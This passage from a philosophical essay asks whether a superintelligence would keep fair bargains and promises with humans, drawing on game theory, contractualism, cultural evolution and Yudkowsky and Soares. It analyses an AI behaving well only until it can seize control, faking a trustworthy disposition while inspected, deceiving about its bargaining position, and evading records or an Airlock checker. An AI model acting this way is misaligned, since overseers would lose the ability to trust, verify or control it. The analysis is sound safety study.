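An agent can also improve its bargaining position by making the other side's worse. Start with fallbacks of 30 and 30, and suppose A threatens to destroy B's fallback, which would also lower A's own by 10. If B believes the threat, the disagreement point becomes (20, 0) and the surplus becomes 80. A now gets 60 and B gets 40, so A gains 10 from a threat it never carries out. The philosopher John Rawls objected to bargaining theories of justice for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he wrote that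 "to each according to his threat advantage" was hardly a principle of fairness.

Gauthier tried to exclude such threats with a proviso, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. In this example, the proviso would restore the fallbacks of 30 and 30 and the equal split. It would not help people whose work a superintelligence had stopped needing, because an agent can reach a fallback of 100 by building better machines without taking anything from anyone. Gauthier defended the proviso partly by arguing that people won't reliably comply with terms forced on them, but an agent strong enough to enforce its terms would have less reason to worry about that.

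### Fairness that does not start from power

Gauthier's theory is a form of contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those self-interested agents would find it rational to agree to. Contractualism instead defines them as rules that people can justify to everyone affected, whatever their power. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

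In the case where A can have all 100 units without B, one possible principle would let A keep everything because it does not need B's help. B could object that this leaves it with nothing to live on. A could object to a principle requiring it to give up 10 units, since it would lose a tenth of what it has. B's objection is much stronger, and A's ability to do without B does not answer it. Under Scanlon's test, B could therefore reasonably reject the principle that lets A keep everything.

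The test doesn't give an exact split, so people who accept it could still disagree about whether A owes B 10 units or 40. Rawls sought a more definite answer by imagining that the parties choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, so none of them can exploit a strong fallback.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes contractarians as deriving moral reasons from non-moral ones, whereas contractualists assume from the start that the parties have some moral values. Contractarianism is therefore attractive for thinking about an agent whose motives are unknown, since even a completely selfish agent with a fallback of 80 has reason to accept a deal that gives it 90. With a fallback of 100, the same agent has no selfish reason to care about Scanlon's test, and would have to care already about justifying its conduct to people. The contractualist standard protects people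 who have nothing to offer, but the five premises give an agent only the non-moral kind of reason that contractarians start from.

Moore and colleagues call Nash's product contractualist because it models agreement. The label is not very misleading in their scenarios, because no group had more power than another. But when the parties would fare unequally without an agreement, Nash's product gives the stronger party more because it is stronger, which is not an acceptable justification under Scanlon's test.

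### Fair-minded agents who cannot agree

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that two agents can fail to cooperate even if both want to be fair. The paper uses "normative disagreement" to mean disagreement about which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that would benefit everyone. In its simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and enjoy neither unless they go together.

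| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A follows a utilitarian rule and maximises the total payoff, it goes to Bach, where the total is 5 instead of 4. If B follows an egalitarian rule, which favours whichever outcome is best for the worse-off party, it goes to Stravinsky. They end up at different concerts and get nothing. Selfishness isn't the cause, because they would also miss each other if A were the egalitarian and B the utilitarian, when each would go to the concert the other prefers. Under Nash's rule, they would toss a coin and go together to whichever concert it selects. On average A then gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so the product of their payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

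Stastny and colleagues then trained software agents separately and paired them in a game where they collected coins on a grid. Players could collect some coins alone, but others only by moving onto them together, and these shared coins benefited one player more than the other. Some agents aimed to maximize total reward, which meant always taking the shared coins. Others also penalized inequality, which meant letting the disadvantaged player take a solo coin from time to time. Each agent punished a partner that departed from its own rule for cooperating. A score of 1 meant the best possible result under one of the two rules, and 0 meant complete failure to cooperate.

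Pairs that followed the same rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs that followed different rules scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player followed which rule. The low score probably arises because the disadvantaged player takes solo coins and its partner treats this as cheating. When the rules are swapped, each player accepts what the other does.

The researchers also built flexible agents, which accepted either rule and, before punishing a partner, checked whether it was merely following the other rule. Replacing one agent in the worst pairing with a flexible agent raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. But a flexible agent paired with a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's rule. Each agent therefore has some reason to be rigid in case the others are flexible, and if both agents act on that reason, the original conflict returns.

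### Whether greater intelligence would help

A superintelligence would probably avoid some of these failures, because it could distinguish a partner with different principles from a cheat and would think of tossing a coin. When the players' positions are symmetric, so that for every outcome (a, b) there is also an outcome (b, a), every impartial rule accepts a fair coin toss between the best outcomes, and clever agents need only notice this to agree. But people and a superintelligence would not be in symmetric positions, and asymmetric games are where reasonable rules select different outcomes.

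Some of the difficulty does not come from a lack of intelligence. Suppose A has a strategy that holds out for Bach and B has one that holds out for Stravinsky. Each concert is a Nash equilibrium when both players use the strategy that goes with it, and A gets 2 in the Stravinsky equilibrium while B gets 1 in the Bach equilibrium. If both hold out for their own favorite, A gets at most 2, because otherwise A would gain by leaving the Stravinsky equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B gets at most 1. Stastny and colleagues argue that an agent can exceed these limits only by becoming flexible in a way that others can exploit, and that this remains true even if the agents can talk to each other.

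Further thought might also fail to show which rule is right. Gauthier defended minimax relative concession in 1986, moved to Nash's solution in 1993, and by 2013 had adopted a less formal approach closer to his original rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have contested all the conditions behind these rules to some degree, and that some theorists think bargaining has no single rational solution. Each rule keeps one attractive condition by giving up another, and knowing more about the payoffs does not show which to give up, though a more intelligent philosopher might find a decisive argument.

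Intelligence can also make a bargain less fair. The agents in the coin game knew each other's rewards, but real negotiators often have to guess them. If A's fallback is 80 but it convinces B that it is 90, the usual split of the surplus gives A 95 instead of 90. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this kind of deception, and people would have trouble checking its claims.

The best reason for optimism about agreement comes from economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, in which two selfish parties take turns making offers and both lose from delay. In certain cases they settle on Nash's solution without sharing any view of fairness, because each can work out what the other would accept. Highly intelligent agents should be good at such reasoning, so they might avoid the deadlock that keeps agents with rival principles from agreeing. But the settlement still depends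 on what each side has while they bargain. If A has 80 during bargaining and B has nothing, and both are equally patient, they soon agree on 90 for A and 10 for B.

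## What it means that human morality is well tested

Bargaining theory does not settle which compromise is right, so a defender of the argument might appeal to experience instead. People have been dividing harvests, pasture and inheritances for thousands of years, and their present rules are the ones that lasted. Premise 2 is that this test has shown that human morality works. But nobody planned the test, so it matters how it happened and what made some rules last.

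### How groups try out norms

One widely discussed theory, cultural group selection, holds that groups have different norms and that the norms of more successful groups spread. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* describes two ways this could happen among rival gangs of lobster fishers. If radios help one gang, the others can see the antennas on its boats and get radios too. If good bookkeeping helps it, the others may never find out, but good bookkeeping can still become more common because gangs without it tend to fold.

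*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) applies the theory to cattle theft. Suppose one population forbids stealing from anyone who accepts the same rule, while another forbids stealing only from relatives. The first population wastes less on internal theft, so it tends to grow, and outsiders may join it or copy its rule. If only one person in the second population adopts the wider rule, he doesn't get these benefits, because his neighbours would still steal from him.

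The researchers tested the theory on 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya, who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid one another. They compared the groups on 49 norms and used 16 short stories to ask whether someone should help, or avoid harming, a stranger. When the share of variation in norms that lay between two groups rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted chance that a person would favour cooperating with the other group fell by nearly half. Distance had no significant independent effect, but groups with different norms also tended to live far apart (a correlation of 0.93), so the effects of norms and distance are hard to separate. If the theory is right, the testing of human morality favoured norms that helped a group compete with its neighbours, whether or not they protected the neighbours.

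The testing of moral norms was also slow. In 1995, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used evidence from conflicts in Papua New Guinea to estimate that a useful norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups in a region if it spread only when one group replaced another. At that rate, ten thousand years would allow only ten to twenty such changes in succession, although norms can spread much faster by imitation.

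Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but finds little evidence that people blindly copy the majority. People seem to judge norms partly by what they stand to gain, and to change them when they can. If so, foresight helped shape human norms, but influential people could also have shaped them in their own favour.

### Rules that work for reasons nobody knows

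The economist Friedrich Hayek defended inherited morality by appealing to this kind of process. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that rules about property, honesty and contract spread because the groups that followed them grew larger and richer, not because anyone foresaw this result. A reformer who kept only the rules he could justify might therefore discard one that everyone's livelihood depended on. Hayek still thought people could sometimes change a rule, and elsewhere he wrote that they could criticise one by asking whether it fits with the other rules they accept.

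The best-known illustration comes from Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his account of manioc, also called cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape the roots, grate them, and wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days before baking and eating them. This work takes about a quarter of their day.

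Suppose a mother wonders whether she needs every step in preparing manioc. Badly prepared manioc tastes bitter and can make people sick soon after they eat it, and she finds that the quickest way to prevent both is to boil it. Her family seems fine, and she has more time for her children. Years later, some of them develop swollen necks or lose the use of their legs because small doses of cyanide have built up. She would have little reason to blame a food they had eaten for years. Henrich calls practices like the full preparation causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow them can't easily tell what the steps do.

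Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that Tukanoan women take the procedure on faith. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, about the two days of waiting, and she replied that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. This weakens the example as evidence of blind imitation. But the wait also removes cyanide, whether or not the women know it, so the practice can still do more than its users realise.

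Henrich makes the same point about social norms. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, he observes that most people accept monogamous marriage but few can explain why. He and his colleagues have offered one explanation. In a village of 100 men and 100 women, if ten men marry four wives each, only 60 women remain for the other 90 men. At least 30 men will have no wife, and they may be more likely to fight or steal. A village can avoid this problem by keeping to monogamy, even if nobody there has worked out why it helps.

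### Whether a superintelligence could work them out again

The best argument for premise 2 is that inherited norms contain information, since a norm may reflect the results of many trials that nobody wrote down. A reasoner that discards every norm it can't justify may lose those results, and it can't recover them by thought alone if they depended on how people happened to behave.

Intelligence does not always prevent this kind of loss. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* retells Henrich's stories of European explorers who starved in places full of food because they lacked local knowledge. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticise the idea that innovation comes mainly from the power of individual minds, which they call the "myth of the heroic brain".

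But a superintelligence would have much more to work with than a stranded explorer. Chemists have worked out much of what manioc processing does. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that crushing the root ruptures its cells, which exposes the poisonous compound linamarin to an enzyme that breaks it down. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* models a simplified procedure in which peeling, grating, soaking and cooking are each optional. With the order fixed, there are only 16 (2⁴) possible procedures, and anyone who could measure cyanide could try them all.

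Norms would be harder to reconstruct. Thirty norms that a society may or may not have can combine in more than a billion ways, and the effects of a combination may take generations to appear. A superintelligence could compare historical records and simulate societies, but a simulation would need an accurate model of how people behave, and that model could omit effects that are still unknown. The superintelligence would also have to find out which norms people really followed. Smith cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. An agent that learned morality from what people profess could end up with rules that no society had tried.

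Yet the same difficulties affected how well history tested moral norms in the first place. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* notes that solutions improve more slowly when their results are noisy or delayed, as the results of moral norms usually are. If history is too confusing for a superintelligence to learn which norms work, then it probably didn't reliably weed out the bad ones.

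A superintelligence would probably recover much of this information, though perhaps not all of it. Until it did, it would have some reason to be cautious about discarding norms. But it could keep a full record of human morality without living by it. The information is also mostly about how people can live with other people, so an agent that doesn't care whether human societies flourish may have little use for it.

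### Harmful norms that lasted

A norm can last for centuries without being good or fair. Hayek admitted this, and remarked that cockroaches have also survived for a long time. *When Rituals Fail* observes that traditional societies learned to detoxify poisonous plants, yet kept medical practices that were useless or even harmful. The colonisation of the Americas is one of Smith's clearest cases of one culture displacing another, but it is little evidence that the colonists had the fairer norms.

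For roughly a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which often broke the bones and left the women disabled for life. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families continued because a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a husband. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 to a family and the harm from binding takes away 4, so a family that binds gets 6. If a fraction p of other families insist on bound feet, a family that refuses can expect 10 × (1 − p), so binding is the better choice whenever p is above 0.4. When everyone insists, a family that stops alone gets nothing, though all would get 10 if they stopped together. Reformers eventually solved this problem by founding associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The calculation understates how bad the custom was,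 because the family made the choice and the daughter suffered for it.

Honour violence can persist in a similar way. Where courts are weak, a herder who ignores an insult may look like an easy target for thieves, so each man has a reason to take revenge even if everyone would be safer without feuds. Some families have killed a daughter they accused of disgracing them, partly because their neighbours would otherwise have shunned the whole family. Smith describes models in which punishment can keep any norm in place, provided people also punish those who fail to punish violators. So the blame that makes cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma can also enforce cruelty.

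Someone who defends human morality as well tested can reasonably reply that only the norms of compromise and cooperation need to have passed the test. But they then need a way to distinguish those norms from harmful ones, and a norm's age isn't enough, since foot-binding was old too. They have to explain why promises and fair division work, and a superintelligence could assess that explanation without deferring to tradition.

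### The conditions of the trial

Even a sound practice can fail when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without understanding it may be unable to adapt it to a new situation. People who do understand a technique may still be unable to follow it. In a passage that a reader quotes beneath Mercier and Morin's essay, the physician Hans Rosling recalls a 1981 outbreak of paralysis in a district where everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing. After a terrible harvest, the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had and came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the fields, even though they still knew the roots needed processing.

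Human norms developed mostly among people who were roughly equal in strength, had similar minds, depended on one another, interacted repeatedly, and could see how others behaved. If one of these conditions no longer holds, the norms might still work, but their past success is weaker evidence that they will.

Wood (2024), in *Superintelligence and ethics*, considers the idea that centuries of cultural evolution would make human ethics convincing to a superintelligence. He replies that peaceful coexistence depends on an approximate balance of power, which superintelligence could upset. A few people acting together can overpower even the strongest person, but they might have no chance against a superintelligence. In a multipolar world, a balance might hold among the superintelligences but probably not between them and people. Human history does include dealings between very unequal parties,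 but the stronger side broke many of their treaties.

Repeated dealings encourage good conduct mainly when each party will want something from the other next time. A superintelligence might deal with people every day for centuries, but if it could seize control permanently, it might behave well only until it was ready to do so.

Mutual dependence would probably last only until machines could replace human workers, as in the example of the town and its power station. In Handley and Mathew's study, the Rendille depend on friendly relations with the larger and militarily stronger Samburu. They favoured cooperating with the Samburu even more often than with another Rendille clan. Norms can evidently adjust to dependence, but in this case the weaker side adjusted its norms.

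People also have similar needs and emotions, so they can guess what others will resent, and most feel ashamed when others blame them. A superintelligence trained on human writing might predict people extremely well without feeling any shame, while people might struggle to predict it at all. The condition of similarity would then probably not hold, and blame would influence the superintelligence much less than it influences people.

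It is harder to say whether people could observe a superintelligence's conduct. Observation seems to matter, since Smith reports that people change how much they cooperate when there are signs that they are anonymous. Engineers can record what a computer does far more completely than neighbours can watch a person. But the record is of little use to people who can't understand it, and a superintelligence might find ways to act without being recorded. Other superintelligences would probably be better observers than people.

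### Street's argument about evolution and moral belief

The philosopher Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), draws a very different lesson from the evolution of morality. She argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and she contends that realists cannot satisfactorily explain how this influence relates to the truth about value.

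Realists could say that evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to moral truth. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Alternatively, realists could say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised the truth. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who felt they ought to look after their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. The same reasoning applies to cultural evolution, since a norm of keeping promises could spread by helping groups prosper even if breaking a promise were not wrong.

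Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, evolution could have given people largely correct values without their ancestors recognising any moral truths, because it made people enjoy many things that helped them survive, and people tend to value what they enjoy. If they are not, human values are mostly mistaken, and a realist can accept that. This may reassure someone who already believes that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, but it would be less helpful to a superintelligence that wanted to know whether that belief is true.

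Street's argument does not make the norms less useful. If keeping promises spread because it helped groups prosper, that is a reason to think it useful, at least in similar conditions. A superintelligence could comply with the norm, or adopt it, without believing it expressed a moral truth.

The case for endorsement is more vulnerable. The cross-cultural surveys found that many societies approve of returning favours and paying debts, but their agreement is only weak evidence that these things are truly valuable if people would approve of them either way. It might therefore give a superintelligence little reason to value promise-keeping for its own sake. The more successfully a defender of premise 2 explains moral beliefs by their usefulness, the less moral truth is needed to explain them. Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of the valuer, and a superintelligence might start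 with very different attitudes from ours.

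## Whether a rational agent keeps agreements when cheating would pay

An agent may agree that keeping promises is a useful practice and still wonder why it should keep a particular promise. Thomas Hobbes gave this thought to a character he called the Foole in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651). Two people make a covenant, an agreement that at least one of them will carry out later, and the first does his part. The Foole asks why the second should do his if he would be better off taking the benefit and giving nothing back. The Foole admits that people may call this unjust, but he doubts that it is always unreasonable, especially when the breach would let a man neglect "not onely the dispraise, and revilings, but also the power of other men". The superintelligence with the power station reaches that position when it finishes its machines and no longer needs the town.

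Hobbes replies that an act can be unreasonable even if luck makes it turn out well. Without a common power to keep the peace, nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he can't sensibly stake his life on their mistakes. Hobbes also thinks it unreasonable to seize a throne by rebellion, because the attempt will probably fail and success would teach others to try it too.

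This is a good reply to someone who announces his policy or is likely to be caught, but a weaker one to someone who can break a covenant secretly. It also assumes that he needs allies. Hobbes thought that clever people hardly ever win against those who distrust their own cleverness. A singleton could defend itself by its own strength and wit, so Hobbes's argument would give it no reason to keep its word.

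### When the players meet again

Game theorists model part of Hobbes's reply by having the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, and P for mutual defection (5, 3 and 1 in the earlier table). Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Impatience lowers w, and so does any chance that the relationship will end before then.

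A player who always cooperates gets R now, a further wR from the next round, w²R from the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who cheats now gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose cooperation earns a player 3 each round, while cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Steady cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating if the player values each round at least half as much as the one before it, which means a weight, w, of at least 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 in total and cheating 14. At a weight of 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. Even patient players might not cooperate, though, because if each expects the other always to defect, neither can gain by cooperating.

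Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game against one another. Tit for Tat, one of the simplest programs, won the first against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 62. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. But a single mistaken defection can trap two Tit for Tat players in a long series of retaliations, so more forgiving programs do better when players make mistakes. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that exploit an opponent that simply tries to raise its own score. The opponent ends up cooperating, while the exploiter takes the larger share of the gains. All of Axelrod's programs had the same payoffs and power to retaliate, so the tournaments are a poor guide to dealings in which only one side can punish the other.

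Suppose a superintelligence can end its relationship with people and take what it wants, getting 3.5 in every later round instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The threshold for w becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 3.5), or about 1.33. A weight can't be greater than 1, so no degree of patience sustains cooperation. More patience increases the gain from cheating. At a weight of 0.9, the superintelligence gets 30 in total from cooperating and 36.5 from cheating. At a weight of 0.99, the totals are 300 and 351.5.

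An AI that isn't yet strong enough to do this may behave very well. Suppose that, based on patience alone, it would give continuing the present relationship a weight of 0.9, but in each round there is a one-in-ten chance that it becomes strong enough, whatever either side does. The weight falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. This is still above 0.5, so the AI does best to cooperate until it becomes strong enough and then stop. People could watch it keep every promise for years and learn very little about what it would do once it was strong enough.

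Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss such endings in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a player has nothing to lose by defecting in the tenth. Tournament designers can avoid this problem by hiding the number of rounds, but in real life it is sometimes obvious that the game is over. Yudkowsky and Soares think it was obvious to the European powers once Native American tribes could no longer resist, and those powers drove the tribes from land they held by treaty.

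### Being the kind of agent that keeps its word

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier tried to answer the Foole even for the last round by asking which disposition serves an agent best, rather than which individual act does. A straightforward maximizer breaks an agreement whenever breaking it pays. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with others disposed to keep them, even when cheating would pay, and doesn't cooperate with anyone else. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and get 3 each, while straightforward maximizers would find no partners and get 1.

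People can't read each other that well, but Gauthier thought they do better than chance. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit a constrained one when they meet. If a share r of the population is constrained, an agent that meets someone at random can expect:

- as a constrained maximizer, 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
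- as a straightforward maximizer, 1 + 4rq

Both start from the 1 that mutual defection pays. Successful cooperation adds 2, falling victim to a cheat costs 1, and cheating someone adds 4. Gauthier's condition for constraint to be the better disposition is, with these payoffs,

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If half the population is constrained, constraint is the better strategy only when cooperation (probability p) is more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation (probability q). When p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximizer can expect a payoff of 1.7 and a straightforward maximizer 1.4. When p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the constrained maximizer can expect 1.4 and the straightforward one 1.8.

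Critics object that an agent gets the benefits of constraint by seeming constrained, whether or not it is. In the same population, an agent that everybody wrongly took for a constrained maximizer would cheat half the people it met and could expect a payoff of 3, more than any honest agent. Gauthier assumed that people can't keep up such a pretence. This is reasonable for humans, who blush and live near the same neighbours for years, but a superintelligence might control everything about itself that people could observe. Celeste Friend added in 2001 that people often become easier to read only after others have come to trust them. If so, their readability can't explain why others first trusted them.

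If the superintelligence could get 3.5 without any agreement, it would have no reason to make one that gave it 3. This would be true even if everyone could see that it was a constrained maximizer and kept every agreement it made.

An agent that can rewrite itself could also adopt a disposition to keep agreements while others are inspecting it, then remove that disposition later. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational to adopt, the acts that follow from it are rational too. His critics reply that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that later makes one act irrationally. For example, someone might prevent a robbery by becoming so reckless that threats don't work on him. If the critics are right, a superintelligence could reasonably drop the disposition once it had served its purpose, unless keeping its word had become one of its final goals.

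### Programs that read each other

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players could cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later explanation of his argument. Two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. So they will both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if they cooperate. In 1985 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Some philosophers extend it to agents who never meet.

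The game theorist Ken Binmore disagreed, arguing that a rational player has to be able to deal with opponents who think differently. A player who can't is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. This objection is especially serious for people and a superintelligence, who might think in very different ways. Two copies of one AI would be much better candidates for superrationality.

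A program that can read its opponent's source code doesn't need to assume that the two of them think alike. It could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code would make the other defect. It could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that simulated each other would never finish.

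Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as its logic proves only true things, no opponent can exploit it. The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each needs a proof about the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

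1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows from the way the programs work, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written differently, even in different programming languages. The original version may need to search through proofs of any length, but the 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited computing power. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine. Other researchers prefer programs that simulate their opponent, which can avoid the endless loop by occasionally cooperating without simulating first.

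FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste, since FairBot could have cheated it safely. So they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but cheats the unconditional cooperator. People who trusted a superintelligence without being able to check it would be in much the same position as the unconditional cooperator.

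### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky, who helped design FairBot, and Soares accept that superintelligences could make reliable deals with one another. Two superintelligences could read and verify each other's minds, or they could jointly supervise the building of a third that both trusted and gradually hand it power. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people couldn't take part in such deals.

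In one thought experiment, a laboratory has an AI that it can still shut down. A reckless developer is two months away from completing another AI, which would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory could let its own AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a promise to give people a good share of the future. Both sides would gain if the AI kept its word, and the AI might be able to bind itself to do so. But the laboratory couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. It would therefore treat an AI that would keep the promise the same as one that would break it, so the AI would gain nothing by being the kind that would keep it.

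Yudkowsky and Soares compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if the chance of getting a working car is above 80%. But the salesmen can tell which buyers know about cars, and they show everyone else the broken cars. A superintelligence could likewise be completely honest with agents that can check its promises and cheat those that can't.

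A sincere promise wouldn't solve the problem either, because a young AI may be wrong about what it will want after it becomes far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares note that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have a human sense of honour, which they think is an evolutionary accident. Keeping promises benefits people largely through their reputation, often much later, and natural selection couldn't easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. It produced a general distaste for cheating instead, as a shortcut. They expect AI training, which works differently, to produce different shortcuts, and a capable AI could calculate when honesty would benefit it.

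This history is a good reason not to assume that an AI would develop honour by itself, but it is much weaker evidence that people couldn't deliberately train an AI to have it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training would produce a strange distortion of promise-keeping that wouldn't benefit humans. The history of human honour does little to support that prediction, though the conduct of present language models is some evidence on whether it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about verification is stronger because it applies even if some AIs would keep their promises.

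### Whether reputation or enforcement would be enough

A superintelligence might still keep its promise to the town to protect its reputation. If supplying the power costs it 10 and breaking the promise would cost it 15 in lost trade with its rivals, it will keep the power on. But this works only if the rivals think that a superintelligence that breaks a promise to humans might cheat them too. The European powers evidently didn't expect their broken treaties to do much harm to their relations with one another. A reputation for honesty towards humans may also be worth less if superintelligences can inspect each other's minds, because the better they can verify each other's promises, the less they need to judge one another by how they treat people.

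Hobbes wanted a state strong enough that the punishment for breaking a covenant would outweigh the gain. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply a similar idea to roughly human-level AIs whose goals conflict with people's. They argue that present law puts these AIs and humans in a prisoner's dilemma. The company that owns such an AI has reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI has reason to resist. Threatening the AI with further punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

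Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from many such exchanges to make peace worth more than victory. In the repeated game, these gains raise R, the payoff from cooperating. If R rises from 3 to 4 for the superintelligence, while ending the relationship still gives it 3.5 a round, the threshold falls from 1.33 to about 0.67, and a patient agent will cooperate.

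The proposal could therefore work if people can offer enough to keep R above 3.5 and if courts can still enforce contracts against the AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that superintelligences would do the enforcing, because each would want protection from the others and they could act as fast as any offender. This could plausibly enforce their agreements with one another, but they might not bother to enforce a promise made to a town.

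*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a mechanism that prevents breaches instead of punishing them. The parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, its only connection to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

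In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The AI may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. The AI asks for a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. The booking doesn't go through because the AI can't prove that it respects the contract. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it when the AI proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa.

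This weakens the claim that people must understand an agent's mind before they can rely on an agreement with it. The family doesn't need to know what the AI wants. The AI has to find the proofs, which may be hard, but the Airlock only has to check them. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, though, that both sides must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of what each action does. A superintelligence might find a mistake in one of these or another route to the outside world. Leaving people free would also be far harder to define formally than a limit on hotel bills. And the mechanism doesn't answer the Foole, since it gives an agent no reason to keep a promise it can break.

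### Which promises people could check

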